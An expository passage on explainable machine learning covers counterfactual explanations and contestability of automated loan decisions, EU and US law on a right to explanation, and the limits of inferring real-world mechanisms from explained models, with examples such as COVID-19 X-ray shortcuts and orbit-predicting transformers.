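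The simplest measure is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the advice. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, or designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its output. According to Mishra and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduces overreliance but demands more effort. In the third apartment experiment, people who had already estimated a price had presumably noticed the extra bathrooms, which may be one reason it works.

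Judging first can also make people stick to their own mistakes. The neurosurgeons always judged the scan before seeing the model's prediction. By keeping their own answers, they avoided 42 of the model's errors but also kept 58 wrong answers that the model would have corrected. They therefore made 16 more errors than the model alone over all 759 decisions. No group saw the prediction first, so we can't tell how many of the 58 errors were due to the order. A hospital could run that comparison with its own doctors and model, and count separately how often doctors accept wrong predictions and how often they reject correct ones.

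## What explanations give people affected by a decision

A loan officer can overrule a model, but the applicant can only respond to the decision she receives. If she is refused a loan, she may want to understand why. She may want *recourse*, which means finding out what she could change about herself to get a better decision next time. Or she may want *contestability*, the ability to show that the refusal was wrong and have it reversed.

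An explanation can serve one of these aims and be useless for another. "You would have got the loan with $14,000 in your account" gives a rejected applicant advice for her next application. It does not help her if the bank has recorded her balance incorrectly, or if she would have repaid the loan with the balance she has. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that an applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal as correct and wants to become someone who gets the loan and repays it, whereas one who contests the refusal believes that she would have repaid it anyway. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that contesting a decision is adversarial, because the bank may not want anyone to find its mistakes.

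### Counterfactuals as advice

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. A program looks for the input x′ that gets the desired output and differs as little as possible from the applicant's real input x. In simplified form, it minimises

λ × (model's output for x′ − desired output)² + distance between x and x′

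and raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. The search only needs to run the model on altered inputs, so the bank can keep the formula secret. Dollars and years are not comparable, so the distance divides each change by how much that feature typically varies between people:

distance = Σ |change in feature k| ÷ typical spread of feature k

The invented formula adds income in thousands of dollars, twice the balance in thousands of dollars, and half the age in years. The applicant scores 74 and needs 94. Suppose the typical spread is $15,000 for income, $10,000 for balances and 10 years for age.

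| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Balance from $4,000 to $14,000 | 94 | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0 |
| Income from $50,000 to $70,000 | 94 | 20 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.3 |
| Age from 32 to 72 | 94 | 40 ÷ 10 = 4.0 |

The search returns the first change, and no combination of the three is closer. If balances had a spread of only $5,000, the first change would have a distance of 2.0, and the bank would advise her to earn more instead. So which change is closest depends on a scale the bank chooses, and that scale may have little to do with what she would find easiest.

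Huang and Grote draw on work by Karimi and colleagues to point out another weakness, which is that a counterfactual describes a different situation without explaining how to reach it. The search treats the features as independent, but a rise in income usually leads to more savings. If the applicant found a job that paid $10,000 more and saved half of the increase, her score a year later would be 60 + 18 + 16.5 = 94.5. According to the counterfactual about income, she needed a raise twice as large. Karimi and colleagues would search for the easiest action instead of the nearest input, but this requires a causal model of how each feature affects the others, which a bank may not have.

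Such advice also assumes that the applicant is the one who should change. Huang and Grote point out that this is misleading if the decision was unjust.

### What counts as a wrong decision

To contest a decision, a person needs a standard for judging it wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues define two, both based on the decision-maker's own aims. A bank wants to lend only to people who will repay, so by one standard its decision is *normatively correct* if it lends to someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not.

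The bank cannot see the future, so it sets a threshold τ for the probability of repayment. This gives a second standard, which differs from what the bank actually does:

epistemically correct decision: lend if the true probability of repayment, given the person's true features, is above τ

actual decision: lend if the model's estimate, given the recorded features, is above τ

Suppose the bank requires at least an 80% probability of repayment. If 75% of people with the applicant's features repay, refusing her is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect if she would have repaid. If the true figure is 85% and the model underestimates it, or if the bank has the wrong data about her, the refusal is also epistemically incorrect.

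These definitions leave out some complaints, such as an applicant's objection that an 80% threshold is too strict or that a bank should not consider age at all. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside because they want grounds that the bank has to accept if it takes its own policy seriously.

### An error somewhere nearby

An explanation that looks absurd does not prove that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on records of 1,000 German credit applicants and computed counterfactuals for the people it refused. One had asked for 1,344 marks, and according to the counterfactual, the model would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money raised this applicant's chances.

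If asking for a larger amount should never help an applicant, the model must be wrong about at least one of these two amounts. But its mistake may be approving the larger request, and if it should have refused both, the real applicant has no grounds for a reversal.

A small example based on theirs shows the gap. Each applicant has one feature, x, which equals their true probability of repayment. The bank should lend when x is at least 0.5. Its faulty model estimates the probability as 2x for applicants with x below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for everyone else.

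- An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and a refusal. Her counterfactual is someone at 0.26, who gets an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. The difference looks arbitrary, but her refusal is correct and the mistake is the other person's loan.
- For an applicant at 0.6, LIME correctly reports that a higher x lowers the model's estimate, which is the wrong direction. Her estimate is 0.8 instead of 0.6. Yet she should get the loan and does, and so does everyone close to her.

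An applicant can prove even less with LIME than with the counterfactual, because LIME can expose wrong probabilities even when every decision is right. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about *Anchors*, a method that lists conditions under which a model almost always makes the same decision. An applicant may know that people with good savings should get long loans, and see from the anchor that the model refuses many of them. This shows that the model is wrong about some people. If she has good savings herself, the model was also wrong to refuse her, but she can prove this from the rule and the refusal alone, without the anchor.

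The argument is sound, but the absurd counterfactual in its best example was also an excellent reason to distrust the whole model. The researchers had deliberately let the decision tree grow too complex, and it was correct for 68% of test applicants, whereas approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%. Evidence that the model was flawed would matter more to a regulator than to the applicant who wanted 1,344 marks.

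An explanation that shows an applicant narrowly missed a threshold is weaker evidence of a mistake than an absurd explanation, because any threshold separates people who are almost identical. Under the three-weight formula, the bank would refuse our applicant with $13,999 in her account and accept her with $14,000, and neither decision is necessarily a mistake.

### Evidence that supports a reversal

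Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that do concern the decision itself.

The most convincing ground for contesting a decision is that the data was wrong. Suppose the bank overlooked an applicant's $10,000 savings account. With the correct balance, she scores 94, which is enough for approval. If the bank trusts its model, it has to accept that result. To make this case, she needs to see the data the bank used, and she needs *what-if access*, the ability to find out what the model returns for the corrected values.

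Another kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, the disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 such models, which differ only in arbitrary choices such as the random numbers at the start of training, and 30 of them would approve the applicant. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models get it wrong. In general, if the data about her are accurate,

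chance of an epistemically incorrect decision ≥ the smaller of the share of models that approve and the share that refuse

The 30% applies to the bank's procedure before it has picked a model. It does not show that this refusal is a mistake, because if refusing her is correct, the 30 models that approve her are wrong. Even if all the models agreed, they could share an error. Disagreement between the models is therefore a strong reason for a person to examine the case, but on its own it is a weaker reason to reverse the decision than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest.

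The last kind is evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce her drafts, and a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decisions should rest on all the available evidence, and offer a proof that an ideal predictor makes no more normatively incorrect decisions when it has more features. Strictly, this holds only for a decision threshold of one half. A bank that requires an 80% chance of repayment already turns away many people who would repay, and new evidence could lead it to turn away more. But the average loss from its mistakes cannot rise if the bank counts a default as four times as bad as losing a good customer.

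In practice, the applicant will submit only evidence that helps her, and the bank has no model that can assess a job contract, so she has to persuade a person. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation, and think the bank should be most willing to listen when its model is inaccurate or its prediction for her is uncertain.

### What counterfactuals can still do

Huang and Grote set a lower bar for contestability. They require only evidence strong enough to trigger a review, even if it is not strong enough to overturn the decision. By this standard, the applicant with the 1,344-mark request has a good case. At least one of two decisions about nearly identical requests is wrong, and a lender could reasonably be expected to find out which.

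Their strongest example is discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that the employer's model would have invited him had he been white, he does not need to prove that he would have done the job well, because the dependence on race is itself the wrong and it concerns his own case. In the loan examples, the counterfactual was only a clue to a mistake somewhere in the model. Freiesleben and colleagues did not consider complaints about discrimination, so their result does not count against this use of counterfactuals.

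Even so, the right counterfactual may not be enough. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. A lawsuit argued that the tests were irrelevant to the work and screened out people with certain mental health conditions. The counterfactual "with a better test result, you would have got an interview" would support his case, but he would still have to show that his condition caused the low score and did not affect his work.

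The person must also be given that counterfactual rather than a harmless one. An employer could truthfully tell Behm that more work experience would have got him an interview. Huang and Grote call choosing explanations that suit the decision-maker *explanation hacking*, a term from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. Giving people every relevant counterfactual is not practical. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept a white man with the same record, so someone would have to test combinations of features too. Three yes-or-no features give 7 combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. Finding that none of them changes the decision would not rule out discrimination either, because the model may use postcodes that reveal race rather than race itself.

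For other errors, Huang and Grote are almost as pessimistic as Freiesleben and colleagues. They imagine Aisha, who is refused a mortgage because the bank has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual might happen to alert her to the ratio, but showing her the record would be simpler and would reveal any error. They also imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. A counterfactual tells him that the prediction would change if he ate meat. The prediction presumably relies on the link between vegan diets and low iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. The counterfactual helps him see that he should mention this missing fact, but the fact itself is what undermines the prediction.

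Huang and Grote therefore want people to query the model themselves, several times, with the help of a case worker who knows the law and the subject. This is close to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. But unlimited queries could let outsiders reconstruct the model or infer private information from it, and people who already have advantages may be better at using the answers to improve their scores. Case workers also need salaries, and Huang and Grote do not say how much of this cost is tolerable.

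### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people are owed explanations because they have an interest in *informed self-advocacy*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a strong interest in being able to look after themselves within institutions that have power over them. They need to plan around an institution's rules and to object when it treats them wrongly.
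2. They cannot do this without knowing the rules and how the institution applied them.
3. Opaque automated decisions deprive them of this knowledge.
4. The interest is important enough to justify the cost of explanations.

So institutions that make such decisions owe explanations to the people affected.

Critics mostly attack the second and fourth steps. Huang and Grote summarise two such critiques. Taylor (2024) argues that explanations of algorithms can ignore the context of a decision or miss the factors that really made the difference. If so, people could receive an explanation and still lack the knowledge they need for self-advocacy. Taylor would rather assess how such models affect society. Taylor also objects, as do Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), that a right to explanation demands more transparency than people expect of service companies, public policy or even good science. Karlan and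 Kugelberg conclude that there is no such right.

The objection about standards has some force, because a bank manager who refused a loan in 1980 could not have described everything that influenced her. But applicants could ask her for reasons, correct a mistake and offer new facts, and automating the decision may remove those opportunities. Huang and Grote reply that the critics' alternatives neglect individual agency. An audit might show that a model is right about 95% of people, which is valuable, but it doesn't help someone in the other 5% who could have proved the mistake.

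Taylor's objection to the second step is harder to answer because the limits of counterfactuals and LIME support it. A person who wants to contest a decision often gains more from seeing her data and getting a hearing than from an explanation of the model. Vredenburgh's first premise supports a right to data access and a hearing at least as well as a right to an explanation.

### Justification instead of explanation

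Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that a refused borrower needs a justification. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to state the facts, cite the law and give an argument that leads to her decision, but nobody expects her to describe the neurons that fired while she was deciding. Górski thinks feature attributions resemble a description of those neurons. In earlier research he cites, lawyers were unsure what to make of passages that such methods had highlighted.

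He compares a credit score to expert testimony. A Polish court may rely on an expert but cannot justify its judgment merely by saying that the expert decided the matter. A bank should likewise explain which facts about the applicant mattered, why they are relevant to lending, and how the score fitted into its procedure.

A justification would give the applicant something to argue with. If the bank says her income is unstable, she can produce three years of payslips. But a good justification may have nothing to do with the decision. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from a borrower's file and the output of explanation methods, with added logical rules to guard against invented facts. A bank could then give every refused applicant a convincing and respectable reason that played no part in the model's calculation.

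Courts reduce this danger by allowing appeals, since a higher court can overturn a judgment if the stated reasons are bad, whatever the judge was really thinking. Górski's proposal needs a similar rule. If the applicant disproves the bank's reason, the bank should have to decide again, and it should not be allowed to give a new reason each time.

### European law

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, Article 22(3) normally gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The articles do not contain the words "right to an explanation", and only recital 71, part of the non-binding introduction, mentions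 an explanation of the decision.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. In SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023), a bank had refused a loan after a German credit agency calculated the applicant's score. This left a possible gap, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank could say its decision was not fully automated. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

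In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she could demand an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Górski reports that courts in Amsterdam and Austria had earlier required companies to disclose only the general weights of the factors, not the reasons in the individual case.

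Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already supports access to their three kinds of evidence. The right to express a point of view could include presenting new facts, and recital 71 calls for companies to correct inaccurate data. They also make a more ambitious claim, that people may learn how much equally good models disagree, but they present it as an interpretation, not settled law.

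Since 20 November 2026, lenders have also had to follow national laws based on the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment of a borrower involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee approves each refusal. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision, state her point of view, and request a review. Article 18(3) requires the assessment to use relevant and accurate information about her finances, which should help borrowers whose records contain errors. Górski notes that the directive does not define "logic", which could mean anything from the list of data used to the full formula.

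Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It is unclear when people can start using this right. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with some exceptions, and Article 86 is not one of them. But the rules that classify systems such as hiring software as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A rejected job applicant could argue that she has the right now, and the employer could reply that no such system is legally high-risk yet.

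Article 86 may add little for consumer loans. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore displaces it. Because of the phrase "to the extent", Article 86 could arguably still apply if the directive provides a weaker right.

### American law

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a refused applicant is entitled to an *adverse action notice* with the principal reasons for the decision. According to the official interpretation, which Shanklin and colleagues examine, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This rule is stricter than Górski's proposal in that it forbids giving a respectable reason that the model did not use, but weaker in that the lender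 does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated in 2022 that these duties apply fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation remained in force. In 2026 the bureau removed Regulation B's "effects test," under which a seemingly neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its results, but it kept the duty to send notices.

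An accurate notice can still omit the factor an applicant most needs to check. Shanklin and colleagues show this with a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the principal reasons. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the factors. In their example, late payments raise the applicant's risk score by 3 points and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise it by 4, but neither has any effect alone.

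| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit incorrectly, correcting that record would lower her risk score more than correcting either listed factor, but she would have no reason to check it. Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one, shown in the last column, would solve the problem in this example but not in others. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear important. Letting applicants see all the recorded data would avoid the need to choose a ranking.

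Criminal courts have accepted less explanation than lenders must provide. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis objected that the judge had considered his COMPAS risk score at sentencing although the formula was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the score had not determined it and the judge had given other reasons. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The Wisconsin court also noted that Loomis could check the answers and records behind his score. He could have found an error in his data, but without the formula or a way to test it with different inputs, he could not have shown that correcting the error would have changed his score.

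## Whether explaining a model explains the world

A refused borrower wants to know how the bank's model treated her. An economist who studies default has a different use for the same model, because she hopes to learn from it why people fail to repay. She might reason as follows:

1. The model predicts defaults accurately.
2. The explanation is faithful to the model.
3. Therefore the explanation shows why people default.

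Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, cite research from neuroscience, physics, economics and medicine that explains models in the hope of learning about the world. They argue that conclusions about the world do not follow from explaining a model, even if the predictions and the explanation were perfect.

### A barometer that forecasts storms

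Suppose low air pressure (x₁) causes storms (y), and storms occur on exactly the days when the pressure is low. Over 1,000 days, the pressure is low on 500, and a barometer (x₂) is wrong on 10, five when the pressure is low and five when it isn't. A model whose only input is the barometer, and which predicts a storm whenever the barometer reads "low", is right on 990 days. A faithful explanation attributes the predictions entirely to x₂, because the model uses nothing else.

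Now someone turns the needle to "low" every morning. The model predicts a storm every day, but the weather stays the same:

chance of a storm when the barometer reads "low" by itself = 495 ÷ 500 = 99%

chance of a storm when someone sets the barometer to "low" = 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50%

A forecaster needs only the 99%, and reliabilist philosophers hold that a good track record can justify believing a model's predictions. But someone who wants to know what causes storms needs the other figure, which records of ordinary days do not contain. In the bank's data, a low balance may predict default without causing it, as a barometer predicts storms. If unstable work causes both low balances and defaults, a gift of $10,000 would raise an applicant's score without making her less likely to default.

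Even if a barometer never erred, tests on ordinary days could not distinguish a model that used its reading from a model that used the air pressure itself, because the two would make the same prediction every day.

### What the two checks leave out

Oh and Jin describe the economist's reasoning as a chain. The phenomenon, f, turns circumstances into outcomes. The model, h, approximates f, and the explanation, g, approximates h. A researcher checks that the model is reliable by comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and that the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison shows how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, which Oh and Jin call its *structure*. She can learn more about outcomes from better predictions and more about the model from better explanations, but she still has no evidence that the model works the way the phenomenon does.

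### Letters on an X-ray

In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way and tested them on images from other hospitals. The positive training images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones from a collection of 112,120 taken at a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore matched the diagnosis exactly.

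The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, whose sources were more alike, also did badly on the other dataset. Simpler models did no better. DeGrave and colleagues considered whether Spanish patients who had the virus without visible signs on their X-rays could explain the gap, but it remained when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted such signs.

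Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as one would hope, but also the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Since such maps can mislead, the researchers tested them by swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image and comparing the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. In the negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold, and only four random patches had a larger effect. In the positive image, the odds fell by a factor of about 280, more than with any random patch.

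Oh and Jin use this study as their simplest case. The maps correctly showed that the networks relied on the letters, but they highlighted a letter the same way as a cloudy lung. A reader had to know what radiologists look for and where the images came from to tell the shortcut from a sign of disease. A reader who knows this can easily reject the letters, because a printed letter cannot be such a sign. Accepting a highlight in the lung is harder, because it might reflect an infection or a difference in how two hospitals process their images.

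### Shortcuts that pass every test

DeGrave and colleagues also found a shortcut that might not lower performance at a new hospital, and so might give no warning. Their networks relied on how patients were positioned. In one negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700. Positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, so some of the performance the networks kept at new hospitals may also have come from this shortcut.

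Oh and Jin extend this to a case where posture matches the diagnosis in every population that researchers could test. A network that detects disease and a network that detects posture would then make identical predictions. Testing at another hospital would distinguish them only if the match failed there. One sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would be enough. If no such patient turns up, researchers have to edit signs of disease into an image without changing the posture, or find a ward that positions everyone in the same way. Both approaches require knowledge of the disease or the ward that researchers cannot get from the model.

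A perfect match between posture and disease is an extreme assumption. Many real shortcuts will fail at some hospitals, so testing at fifty rules out more of them than testing at two. Researchers can also choose data that breaks the match. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports advice from DeGrave and Janizek that every hospital should contribute both positive and negative images, so that a model cannot rely on differences between hospitals to detect the disease. Later work, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, reports shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This result is encouraging, but it covers only the shortcuts that researchers tested for.

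### A model that is never wrong

Oh and Jin argue that even if a model uses no shortcuts and agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input, a gap remains between explaining the model and explaining the phenomenon, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

For example, a pupil might add two numbers column by column, carrying the 1, while a model adds them as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, by combining a rough estimate with a memorised last digit. If neither makes mistakes, the model predicts all the pupil's answers. But a faithful explanation of the model describes the estimate and the memorised digit, neither of which the pupil uses. Another model might carry the 1, and a researcher who happened to study that one would form a true belief about how the pupil adds. But she would have the same evidence as a colleague who studied the first model and formed a false belief. Oh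 and Jin conclude that she was lucky and that her belief is not knowledge.

Any theory that scientists test only by its predictions has rivals that predict the same things, so one could object that this argument would count against those theories too. But scientists choose between such rivals using other evidence, which is Oh and Jin's point. Neural networks also deserve more suspicion than most theories, because training rewards any computation that gives the right output, whereas a physicist writes a theory to describe a mechanism.

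Another reply is to build the mechanism into the model. Engineers could force an X-ray network to estimate the damage to the lungs first and to base its diagnosis only on that estimate. A faithful explanation would then describe a real causal path. Oh and Jin answer that the engineers supplied this path themselves, and that the network can still estimate the damage in a way unrelated to the biology. They are right about the path, but such a model could still measure how strong an assumed cause is, much as physicists often assume the form of a law and learn its constants from data.

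### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested the inference on a phenomenon whose structure is known. In the seventeenth century, Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did would also arrive at Newton's law.

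Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights, the type of network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean they accounted for all the variation in the true positions.

They then tested the network on a new kind of task. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should need only a few examples to learn other quantities that depend on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. They made 100 small datasets of such quantities, trained a copy of the network on each, and compared the copies' predictions for different orbits. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

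The network did no better with the force itself. The researchers gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula that matched its outputs. On five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three did not include distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities instead, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law every time.

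This is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without having learned the mechanism. It is weaker evidence that such networks cannot learn the mechanism, because the data format contributed to the failure. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network initially treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network never fully learned which bins were close together, which made it unlikely to learn a law that depends on distance.

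Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. Newton's laws require only two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The acceleration depends on the force at the current position. A network given only two positions therefore has to compute something like the force, whereas one given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue it. The researchers used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity in the networks. The table gives the approximate R² of the best probes.

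| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Both networks learned from the same orbits, but they seem to work differently inside, as in the example of the two ways of adding. The network given a hundred positions also made more accurate predictions. A scientist who chose the most accurate model and explained it faithfully would therefore rediscover Kepler's ellipses but not Newton's force.

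The Newtonian result also depended on already knowing Newton's equation. Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because the equation needs only two, and they acknowledge that a probe can find only what researchers already know to look for. Probes can detect information in a network without establishing that the network uses that information, as the experiments on random networks showed.

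### What could happen and what does

A model can still be useful to science if it suggests a mechanism without proving it. A *how-possibly explanation* describes what could produce a phenomenon, and a *how-actually explanation* describes what does produce it. Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) illustrates the difference with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation.

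Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square, and he repeated this until no coin needed to move. The board ended up segregated, although the rule allowed any coin to stay in a local minority. This was a how-possibly explanation, because it showed that mild preferences could segregate a city without any institutional racism. Showing that they actually do so requires evidence from real cities, and Sullivan reports that researchers found some limited evidence only many years later.

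She calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target *link uncertainty*. She thinks this, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding the world through machine learning. Nobody needs to know whether Schelling's rule ran on a board or on a computer. Similarly, a climatologist can learn about the climate from a model that computes factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, without knowing which of the two common procedures the programmer chose.

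Critics doubt that neural networks are like this. A climatologist can ignore the procedure for computing a factorial because she knows a short rule that gives the answer for every number. Nobody has such a rule for recognising a handwritten 7. Even at 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images, or about 10²³⁶, and people have labelled only a minute fraction of them. Schelling also chose his rule and could reason about its consequences, whereas a network's rule comes out of training and is usually too complicated for anyone to reason with.

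The dispute also depends on what counts as understanding. According to Oh and Jin, Räz and Beisbart accept that how-possibly explanations can provide a weak kind of understanding, which is a grasp of how things in some domain are connected. Understanding in their stricter sense, which means understanding why something happens, requires a how-actually explanation.

The two sides are closer than they sound, because evidence can connect a model to the world only if someone knows what hypothesis the model represents. Researchers could test Schelling's explanation in real cities because they could read it and ask people about their preferences. With a black box that predicted segregation equally well, they would have had nothing to ask about. Sullivan partly agrees, since she thinks the high-level features a model relies on matter, even if its inner details do not. In *Inductive risk, understanding,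 and opaque machine learning models*, she adds that when more is at stake, scientists need both more transparency and more outside validation.

Oh and Jin think that even a how-possibly explanation needs some outside support. A faithful explanation of the X-ray networks showed that they relied on printed letters, but no doctor would treat the letters as a possible cause of COVID-19. A feature is worth testing as a hypothesis only if other knowledge makes it credible.

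### What a model can reveal about a population

Many scientific questions do not concern mechanisms. An economist may simply want to know how often people with low balances default. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) is about analysing models to learn about real-world phenomena, and for questions like hers, basic statistics explains why this can work. If training minimises the average squared error, the best possible model is

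best model(x) = average outcome among all cases with features x

The right-hand side is a fact about the population. If the bank's model comes close to it, the economist can average the model's predictions over real borrowers with low balances to get a good estimate of how often such people default.

This requires her to run the model only on kinds of people who occur in the data. An explanation that uses invented people, such as the high-income renters in the SHAP example, may be faithful to the model but describe nobody in the population. She also has to say how far off her estimate could be, because the model is imperfect and another sample of borrowers would have given a somewhat different result.

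In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) state that a post-hoc explanation supports a discovery only if both the model and the explanation method accurately capture the process that generated the data. They call validating such discoveries a "grand challenge" and note that researchers seldom discuss it. One check they describe is whether different models lead to the same interpretation. This can expose an accident of one training run, but models trained to predict storms from barometer readings will all rank the barometer as important, even though it does not cause storms.

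The asthma term in the pneumonia model shows the limit of this kind of inference. It correctly described the hospitals' past patients, but not the effect of sending asthmatic patients home.

### From association to mechanism

A researcher needs something from outside the model to get from an association to a mechanism. Oh and Jin mention independent theory, converging evidence from systems whose structure is known, and interventions on the phenomenon itself.

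Theory is the easiest of these to apply. Radiologists used it to dismiss the letters at once, and Liu and colleagues used it to decide how many positions to show their network. But theory can be wrong, and a researcher who accepts only the features she expected will never learn anything surprising from a model.

Evidence that supports a model's explanation is most useful when it is unlikely to share the model's errors. If a network highlights one part of the lung and pathologists then find damage there in tissue samples, a quirk of the hospital's X-ray machine is unlikely to explain both findings. A second network trained on the same X-rays would add much less support, because it could have learned the same quirk.

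The most direct test is to change the phenomenon itself, not just the model's input. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters, they changed only the input, so they learned only what their networks used. To learn whether low balances cause defaults, the economist would have to change people's balances. She could give money to randomly chosen borrowers, or compare regions before and after a policy that raised savings in only some of them. If the extra money made no difference to how many people defaulted, low balances would be a predictor of default but not a cause, however much weight the model gave them.

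## What explained models have added to science

A model can help an economist by suggesting that low balances cause defaults, even though she still has to test this on borrowers. Several celebrated discoveries made with machine learning follow this pattern. A model found a regularity, researchers used an explanation of the model to decide where to look, and an experiment or a proof confirmed the result. How much the explanation added depends on how far the researchers could have got with the predictions alone.

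### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

Górski distinguished how a judge reaches a conclusion from how she defends it. Philosophers of science call these the *context of discovery* and the *context of justification*. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and this doesn't weaken the idea, because the dream isn't used as evidence. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies this distinction to neural networks. Duede agrees with other philosophers that opacity is a problem when scientists present a network's output as a finding, as they do with the predicted shape of a protein, or when someone bases a high-stakes decision on it. But he argues that opacity does not matter when the network only helps scientists find a hypothesis that they then justify in another way.

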